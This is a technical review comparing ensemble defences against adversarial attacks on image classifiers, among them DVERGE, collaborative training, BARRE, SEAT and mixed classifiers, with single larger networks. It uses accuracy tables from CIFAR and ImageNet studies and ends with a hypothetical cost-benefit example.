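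Pang and colleagues reported that their ensemble had more than twice the robust accuracy of three ordinary networks, which had 23%, but Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0%.

Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) trains the members so that their gradients point in directions as different as possible. For $N$ gradients of equal length, the lowest possible average cosine between pairs is $-1/(N-1)$, which is −1 (exactly opposite) for two gradients and −0.5 for three. At that value the gradients cancel out, so if the members' scores were linear, no perturbation could change their average. In real networks the gradients cancel only near the original picture. Yu and colleagues found that this can stall an attack without removing the harmful perturbations farther away.

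Transferability Reduced Smooth training (TRS) also penalizes similar gradients, but adds a penalty on gradient length to make each member's loss smoother. Diversity-Regularized Training has a similar aim for certified radii. But *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that lowering a network's Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast its output can change with the input, makes each member more robust but the members less diverse. Perturbations then transfer between them more often, which limits the ensemble's robustness. TRS's penalty on similar gradients has to more than offset this effect.

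To train an ensemble, DVERGE perturbs a picture of, say, a frog until one member's internal representation of it is much like that of a ship. The picture still looks like a frog, but that member tends to call it a ship. The other members then train to call it a frog, so they learn not to rely on the same fragile features as that member. The members take turns, each training on the pictures made using all the others.

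Collaborative training changes which perturbed pictures each member must resist. Bui, Le and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*. Let $x_1$ be a picture perturbed to fool member 1 and $x_2$ the same picture perturbed to fool member 2. Member 1 minimizes

$$C(x) + C(x_1) + \lambda\,p(x_2)\,C(x_2) - \mu\,\bigl(1-p(x_2)\bigr)\,H(x_2)$$

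where $C$ is member 1's classification loss on a picture, $p$ is its probability for the right class, and $H$ is the entropy of its output. The first two terms are ordinary adversarial training. If member 1 already tends to get $x_2$ right, the third term reinforces this. If it tends to get $x_2$ wrong, the fourth term spreads its scores evenly, so that member 2's answer decides the average. Member 2 has the same objective with the roles reversed.

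A later version in *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on pictures where one member's answer could change the ensemble's result. When one of three members is being trained, a picture gets more weight the more the other two differ in the probability they give the right class. The weight applies to extra penalties, one of which discourages the member's scores from changing under attack. Robustness did not improve when Li and colleagues applied that penalty only to pictures on which the other two members were both right or both wrong.

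MRBoost, a boosting method from 2022, optimizes the margin of the whole ensemble, which is its combined score for the right class minus its highest combined score for a wrong one. It treats training as a game in which an attacker looks for the example, wrong class and perturbation that make this margin smallest, while a defender adds and weights members to make it larger. The method has no separate reward for diversity, so members differ only as far as this helps the ensemble on its worst cases.

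### With and without adversarial training

Some of these methods reduce transfer without making the ensemble robust. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attacked each member of three-network ensembles separately, limiting perturbations to 0.03, and measured how many of the perturbations that fooled one member also fooled another. The share was 60% to 70% with ADP, over 80% between two of the three members with GAL, and only 3% to 6% with DVERGE.

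They then attacked each ensemble as a whole, using 50 steps from five starting points. Running ten or twenty times as many steps lowered DVERGE's accuracy by at most about 1 point. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Training | Limit 0.01, three members | Limit 0.01, eight members | Limit 0.03, three members | Limit 0.03, eight members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.1% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 9.3% | 12.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
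| GAL | 9.3% | 38.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 37.4% | 56.5% | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial | 69.1% | 70.9% | 48.2% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 71.4% | 72.3% | 44.1% | 40.8% |

Without adversarial training, DVERGE almost eliminates the transfer of attacks between members, but an attack on all three at once still succeeds on 98% of pictures at a perturbation limit of 0.03. As with ordinary undefended networks, fooling each member uses so little of the permitted perturbation that the attacker has plenty left to fool them together. At a limit of 0.01, fooling a single member uses a larger share of the permitted perturbation, and the diversity helps a great deal.

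Some of these low accuracies may still be overestimates. At a perturbation limit of 0.02, the eight-member ADP ensemble scored 4.9% under the white-box attack but only 0.4% on images perturbed to fool other networks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that ADP masks its gradients.

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training makes the ensemble less robust at the limit of 0.03, by 4 points with three members and 8 points with eight. The loss grows because each added member gives the diversity term more weight. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because a network that learns diverse fragile features has less room for robust ones. But DVERGE also raises the eight-member ensemble's accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 85.0%. The combination is slightly more robust at the limit of 0.01, so DVERGE is useful against weak attackers or those who can't see the ensemble.

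None of these rows is a single network. Bui and colleagues do include one, adversarially trained, in their comparison with ensembles of three. Under AutoAttack, on 1,000 test pictures, robust accuracy was:

| Data and network | One network | Three, trained jointly | Three, ADP | Three, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 16.1% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10, plain network | 25.1% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
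| CIFAR-100, plain network | 15.3% | 15.8% | 23.0% | 25.9% |

All the ensembles were trained adversarially. For the jointly trained ones, the training attacks targeted the three members as one classifier. The CIFAR-100 test limited perturbations to 0.01, and the other tests used the usual limit of 8/255.

Collaborative training beats the single network by 4.7 to 10.6 points, which is 6% to 13% of the single network's risk. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 7.2 and 8.8 points under projected gradient descent, but fell to 4.7 and 6.8 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. With 1,000 pictures, differences of a point or two may be chance, so ADP's 1.5-point gain in the first row is not solid evidence of an improvement.

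AutoAttack also changed which network looked more robust. Under projected gradient descent, the weaker attack, the single residual network scored 41.4% and the plain one 38.0%, but under AutoAttack the plain network was 9 points ahead. The plain network gains more from collaborative training, so the more robust design gains less if the networks are ranked by projected gradient descent and more if they are ranked by AutoAttack.

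### Larger gains from weaker members

A method can enlarge the gain by improving the ensemble or by weakening its members. ADP mostly did the second, even on clean pictures:

| Data and training | Average member's error | Ensemble's error | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.5% | 6.8% | 1.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ADP | 9.5% | 6.6% | 3.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 35.7% | 30.4% | 5.4 points |
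| CIFAR-100, ADP | 39.6% | 29.8% | 9.8 points |

ADP raised the gain by more than 70% on both data sets, but over four fifths of the increase came from the members getting worse. The ensemble's own error fell by only 0.2 points on one data set and 0.6 on the other. The same thing happened under attack in Grefenstette and colleagues' four-member joint ensemble, whose members were poor classifiers on their own.

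Bui and colleagues provide the most direct test of this trade-off. They attacked pairs of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, first each member separately and then the pair, with 20 steps of projected gradient descent:

| Training of the pair | Average member | Ensemble | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 32.05% | 42.9% | 10.85 points | 16% |
| Separate | 40.4% | 43.3% | 2.9 points | 5% |
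| Collaborative | 41.55% | 45.5% | 3.95 points | 7% |

Of the three methods, ADP has by far the largest gain but the least robust ensemble, so choosing a method by its gain would mean picking the worst one. "Separate" is the collaborative objective without its last two terms, so each member trains only on clean images and its own perturbed images.

Collaborative training made the members more robust and raised both the absolute and the relative gain from combining them. Ensembling therefore doesn't have to help less as members become more robust, provided their training takes the rest of the ensemble into account. However, the improvement is small and might shrink under AutoAttack.

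Separating the members' failures accounted for less than half of the gain from collaborative training. Under the attack on the whole ensemble, the share of pictures on which both members were right rose from 36.1% with separate training to 39.9% with collaborative training, while the share on which one perturbation fooled both fell only from 50.3% to 49.5%. With ADP, the attack also fooled both members on 49.5% of pictures, but both were right on only 25.7%.

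Bui and colleagues conclude that an ensemble can't withstand white-box attacks unless its members withstand direct ones. The example of three members with separate weaknesses showed that this isn't true in general. But it fits the networks that people have trained so far, and DVERGE's failure at the limit of 0.03 supports it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The methods that researchers compare with have changed little. The overview of ensemble defences in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes ADP, GAL, DVERGE, TRS and one method from 2022. Two comparisons tested the first four under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with almost the same perturbation limit:

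| Method | Deng and Mu | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 9.1% | 39.1% |
| GAL | 36.8% | 34.7% |
| ADP | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 44.3% |
| Collaborative training (2025) | not tested | 51.8% |

GAL scored under 1% without adversarial training in the tests by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, so adversarial training almost certainly accounts for most of these figures. A difference in adversarial training may also explain the 30-point disagreement about TRS. Li and colleagues trained their TRS ensemble on images perturbed to fool the whole ensemble, and the version Deng and Mu tested may not have had this training.

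The 2025 version of collaborative training scores 7.5 points higher than DVERGE in the same test, with about the same accuracy on clean images (85.7% against 85.4%). Adding its extra penalties to older methods also raised their accuracy under AutoAttack, from 36.1% to 43.0% for ADP, from 34.7% to 44.2% for GAL and from 39.1% to 45.7% for TRS.

These advances in ensemble robustness may not come from combining the members. Li and colleagues also attacked the members one at a time, and their members resisted both direct and transferred attacks better than those of the other ensembles. One of their penalties keeps a member's scores stable under attack, which could make a single network more robust too. Their main comparison includes no single network trained with that penalty, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from combining members and how much from making each member more robust.

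## Choosing between an ensemble and one stronger classifier

Running three networks on every picture takes about as much compute as running one network three times as large. To be worth building, an ensemble therefore has to beat the best single classifier possible with the same compute budget, not just its own members.

### What each option costs

With one small network as the unit, the rough costs are:

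| Option | Training | Memory | Computation per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ members, score averaging or majority vote | $N$ | $N$ | $N$ |
| $N$ members, random selection | $N$ | $N$ | 1 |
| One network, weights averaged over training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One network $N$ times as large | $N$ | $N$ | $N$ |

The last row is only approximate, because memory and computation don't grow in proportion. An image network applies the same filter weights at many positions, so two networks with the same number of weights can differ several-fold in computation. An ensemble and a single network matched on memory may therefore still not match on computation. Training time also matters, since independent members can train in parallel, while boosting methods train each member after the previous one.

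### Equal budgets, different winners

Grefenstette and colleagues compared a pair of networks with one network whose layers were 1.5 times as wide, which gave it about as many weights as the pair. After 500 attack steps on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Classifier | Relative size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 84% | 44% |
| One wider network | about 2 | 85% | 47% |
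| Two networks, trained separately | 2 | not reported | 47% |
| Two networks, trained jointly | 2 | 87% | 52% |

The separately trained pair only ties with the wider network, so the jointly trained pair's 5-point lead comes from joint training. But a jointly trained pair is close to being a single network whose halves don't connect until the final average. On this reading, the experiment shows the benefit of a better architecture for one network, not of combining classifiers.

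The lead may also be smaller than 5 points. A four-member version scored 52% under a 20-step attack but 49.7% under the strongest attack Grefenstette and colleagues tried. They don't report results under that attack for the pair or the wider network.

*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022), which introduced MRBoost, also favours ensembles. Five ResNet-18 networks built by boosting had higher clean and robust accuracy than five trained jointly. The boosted networks also beat a ResNet-152, a much deeper network with slightly more weights than the five together.

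Dbouk and Shanbhag disagree. They argue that ordinary adversarial training of a larger network can match MRBoost's robustness with the same computation, which makes such boosting "obsolete" for anyone who also cares about efficiency. Their own results include two near-matches in computation, measured in millions of arithmetic operations per query:

| Classifier | Operations | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-100 robust accuracy |
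|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-20, MRBoost | 324 | 46.3% | 21.4% |
| One MobileNetV1 | 312 | 46.2% | 23.5% |
| Four MobileNetV1, MRBoost | about 1,200 | 49.4% | 27.0% |
| One ResNet-18 | about 1,100 | 48.7% | 24.2% |

On CIFAR-10 the claim holds to within 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100 the single network is better by 2 points in the first comparison and worse by almost 3 in the second. An ensemble of three MobileNetV1 members needs less computation than the ResNet-18, yet outperforms it by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100. MobileNetV1 is designed to save computation, so it does well here both as the single network and as the ensemble member.

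Much of the disagreement seems to come from how each study enlarged its single network. The 2018 baseline was wider, the MRBoost baseline was deeper, and the 2023 baseline used a different design. The first two studies matched the ensemble's number of weights, and the third matched its computation. The studies also used different attacks. None of the three looked for the best single network within these limits, which is the baseline that matters to someone choosing between an ensemble and a single network. At robust accuracies around 45% to 50%, the choice of design seems to matter about as much as the choice between one network and several.

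### Random selection for the price of one query

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, BARRE, trains members specifically for random selection:

1. Train the first member with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Start the next member from the previous one's weights, and train it on images perturbed to fool the random ensemble, including the new member.
3. Every ten passes through the training data, recompute the odds of drawing each member.
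4. Repeat until the ensemble is complete.

The attack has to include the new member, or that member could lose its own robustness. On CIFAR-10, with five members for the first two designs and four for the last, robust accuracy was:

| Design | One network | Independently trained members | BARRE | BARRE's gain over one network | Share of its risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% | 5.4 points | 9% |
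| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% | 3.7 points | 7% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 3.4 points | 7% |

Most of the gain comes from drawing at random among several networks. BARRE's special training adds between 0.3 and 1.6 points over independently trained members. The overall gain shrinks as the designs become more robust, except on CIFAR-100, where the gains of 3.4, 4.1 and 2.8 points show no clear trend.

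With four members each on CIFAR-10, BARRE and MRBoost are within 0.1 points of each other in robust accuracy for all three designs, and BARRE needs a quarter of the computation per query. Its clean accuracy is lower, by at most 1.5 points. It needs the same amount of training and memory as any four networks.

The robustness figures call for caution, partly because they depend on an attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag developed themselves. A small change to the attack, visiting the members in random order, lowered BARRE's scores by 0.7 to 1.5 points, and further improvements to the attack could lower them again. Adversarial risk also counts only a single attempt. Suppose a perturbation fools two of five equally likely members. It works 40% of the time on the first try, but an attacker who can send the same picture five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Random selection suits situations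 where a failed attempt harms the attacker or gets them blocked.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

The cheapest option keeps one network and trains it once. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness*, describe a method called SEAT that maintains a running average of the weights during adversarial training. After each update to the weights $\theta$, the average $\tilde\theta$ changes to

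$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow \alpha\tilde\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Training continues from $\theta$, and the finished classifier uses $\tilde\theta$.

Averaging the weights of a network's successive versions is related to averaging their scores. If the versions' weights are close to their average $\tilde\theta$, each version's scores are approximately those of the averaged network plus a term proportional to the difference in weights. These terms cancel when the scores are averaged, so the averaged network gives the same scores as an ensemble of all the versions, up to second-order terms in the differences. The approximation fails for separately trained networks because their weights are far apart.

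Wang and Wang compared SEAT with score averaging under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet (WRN-32-10) |
|---|---|---|
| One network, standard adversarial training | 44.4% | 48.2% |
| One network, TRADES | 48.2% | 52.2% |
| Four networks, four training methods | 46.2% | 49.4% |
| Five networks, TRADES at five settings | 49.2% | 53.2% |
| One network, SEAT | 51.3% | 55.7% |

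SEAT beats the better ensemble by more than 2 points with a fifth of the computation per query. The four-method ensemble is less robust than its TRADES member alone. Another member scored 55% under projected gradient descent but only 31% under AutoAttack, so testing only with projected gradient descent, the weaker attack, would have made that member look like a good choice.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of averaging weights, because SEAT has its own learning-rate schedule and the ensembles' members come from other training methods. The main comparison also lacks an ensemble of SEAT networks, which could be better still. Weight averaging doesn't help in every setting. Its benefit fades late in training, once the learning rate is so low that successive versions of the network are nearly identical, and combining SEAT with TRADES lowered the ResNet-18 score from 51.3% to 49.9%.

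Weight averaging adds very little computation, so a fair comparison should try it on both the ensemble's members and the larger single network. Otherwise, readers may attribute to the ensemble an improvement that the single network could also have gotten from weight averaging.

### Buying back clean accuracy

An ensemble can recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Saligrama and Leclerc (2020), in *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, trained ResNet-18 networks against perturbations of different lengths. They measured length as in randomized smoothing and averaged the members' scores. On CIFAR-10, with an attack of length up to 0.5, the results were:

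| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 94.6% | 0.4% |
| One network, trained for length 0.22 | 92.9% | 59.5% |
| One network, trained for length 0.5 | 88.3% | 68.7% |
| Eight networks, trained for length 0.22 | 94.0% | 68.8% |
| Eight networks, trained for length 0.5 | 89.4% | 73.1% |

An ensemble of eight weakly trained networks is as robust as one strongly trained network and makes about half as many errors on clean pictures (6.0% against 11.7%), but it needs eight times as much computation per query.

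In the same figures, ensembling helps the more robust members less, in both absolute and relative terms. It adds 9.3 points for the members trained for 0.22, which is 23% of their risk, and 4.4 points for those trained for 0.5, which is 14%. This is one of the cleaner comparisons available because the design, data, number of members and attack limit are the same. However, Saligrama and Leclerc report the best configurations from five runs, and they didn't use AutoAttack. When Devvrit and colleagues retested a vote of TRADES networks with stronger attacks, three quarters of its gain disappeared.

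Another way to raise clean accuracy is to mix a robust network with an accurate one that has no robustness. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, give each class the probability

$$(1-\alpha)\,g + \alpha\,h$$

where $g$ is the accurate network's probability, $h$ is the robust network's, and $\alpha$ is at least 1/2. An attacker can at worst make the accurate network put all its probability on one wrong class, which contributes $1-\alpha$. The robust network outweighs this if its own lead for the right class stays at or above $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the necessary lead is 0.67.

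The method works because robust networks tend to be confident at the right times. When Bai and colleagues' robust network was right under attack, it led by 0.77 on average, with a median of 0.93. When it was wrong on a clean picture, its lead was only 0.43. The accurate network's average lead when right on clean pictures was 0.98. Two invented examples with $\alpha = 0.6$ show the effect on a picture of a frog:

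| Picture | Accurate network (frog, cat) | Robust network (frog, cat) | Mixture (frog, cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.68 | 0.54, 0.41 |
| Attacked | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.11 | 0.53, 0.47 |

In the first row the accurate network corrects the robust one, and in the second the robust network corrects the accurate one.

Mixing reduces robustness somewhat. With $\alpha$ near 0.5, the mixture had a little over 30% robust accuracy under an attack on the whole mixture, about two thirds of the robust network's own figure. Mixing did not help when the robust member used randomized smoothing and the comparison used the tighter certificates made for smoothing. In that case, a single smoothed network with less noise had the same clean accuracy as the mixture and certified more images.

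### Where the leaderboards stand

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. It excludes classifiers with random elements, such as BARRE. In the tables that accompany its software, whose newest entries date from 2024, single networks lead on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads on CIFAR-10 at 73.71%, and a large transformer called Swin-L leads on ImageNet at 59.68%, with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

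A newer network may have passed the ImageNet figure. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models give up, reports robust accuracies of up to 64% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. But its numbers differ from RobustBench's. For a modified Swin-L with the same clean accuracy in both, *VanillaBench* reports 62.12% robust accuracy and RobustBench reports 58.92%, perhaps because RobustBench counts a stronger attack. *VanillaBench*'s highest figure for CIFAR-10 is also 64%, well below that of RobustBench's top model.

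The highest-ranked combination in the RobustBench tables is MixedNUTS, a 2024 mixture of an accurate and a robust network. It is sixth on CIFAR-10, third on CIFAR-100 and fourth on ImageNet. The tables list the design of its robust member but not the exact network, so the closest comparison is with the best single network of that design:

| Data | MixedNUTS, clean | Single network, clean | MixedNUTS, robust | Single network, robust |
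|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 93.3% | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 75.2% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 78.6% | 58.5% | 59.7% |

The mixture does not raise robust accuracy above that of the best single network. It is about 1 point less robust in each comparison, but its clean accuracy is 2 to 8 points higher, which looks like a very good trade on CIFAR-100.

The only ordinary ensemble of robust networks among the CIFAR-10 entries combines three ResNet-50s. It scores 51.56% and ranks 67th, but the tables don't give its members' scores. This result is weak evidence against ensembles because the tables include no ensemble of today's most robust networks.

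Two Wide ResNets trained by the same 2023 method score 67.31% and 70.69%. Judging by their depth and width, the larger one needs about seven times the computation, and its risk is 10% lower. An ensemble of seven networks of the smaller size would need a relative gain of 10% to match it. In tests by Devvrit and colleagues, an ensemble of three TRADES networks had a relative gain of 5%, and the best ensembles of three networks trained by different methods gained 9% to 15% over their average member. So an ensemble of current networks trained by different methods might well match the larger network, though nobody seems to have tried it.

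Better training achieved more than either. The smaller design scored 59.53% in 2019 and 67.31% in 2023, at the same cost per query.

### Deciding with a small test

A defender can learn most of what they need to choose between an ensemble and one stronger classifier by testing two networks on 1,000 pictures. All figures in this example are hypothetical. Network A is already in use and has an adversarial risk of 45%.

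1. Train a second network, B, by a different method, with weight averaging if it helps. Attack B alone. Its risk is 47%.
2. Measure the overlap. The attacker can fool A and B separately on 42% of pictures, and can fool both with one perturbation on 38%.
3. Work out what random selection would give. On 4% of pictures the attacker can fool either network but not both at once, so an even draw has a risk of $\tfrac12(45 + 47 - 4) = 44\%$, 1 point better than A.
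4. Work out the limit for a vote. Unless A and B pick different wrong classes, a vote among A, B and a third network fails on at least the same 38% of pictures, however good the third network is. A stronger attack could only raise this floor.
5. Attack the average of A's and B's scores directly. The risk is 42.5%, which is 2.5 points better than A.

The last result needs an error estimate. Suppose the pair resists on 50 pictures where A fails, and fails on 25 where A resists. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.9 points, so the true gain is probably between 1 and 4 points. This justifies a larger test, but does not yet justify using ten networks.

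To guess what ten members would add, the defender can borrow the growth curve that Saligrama and Leclerc measured for members trained for length 0.5:

| Members | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 68.7% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 73.4% |

The second member provides just over half of the total gain, and four members provide about 80%. If A's ensemble grows in the same way, ten members would gain about 4.5 points and have a risk of 40.5%. This estimate is rough because it comes from one experiment, in which the members differed only in their random starts. If the pair had gained nothing, ten members would probably gain little too.

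The defender then trains one network of twice A's size, and finds a risk of 43%. If every doubling removes the same share of the risk, a network ten times A's size would have a risk of about 39%. The options are now:

| Option | Training | Memory | Computation per query | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% |
| A or B at random | 2 | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| A and B, averaged | 2 | 2 | 2 | 42.5% |
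| One double-size network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 43% |
| Ten members, averaged | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40.5% (forecast) |
| One tenfold network | 10 | 10 | 10 | 39% (forecast) |

If the compute budget allows only one small network per query, random selection gains just one point and is worthwhile only where attackers can't retry. With twice the budget, the pair and the larger network are too close to tell apart on 1,000 pictures, so the defender should choose based on clean accuracy or on already owning A. With ten times the budget, the single network is forecast to do better, but the 1.5-point gap is small given that both figures are extrapolations. Before committing, the defender should train a single network at four times the budget and two more ensemble members, then compare that network with the enlarged ensemble.
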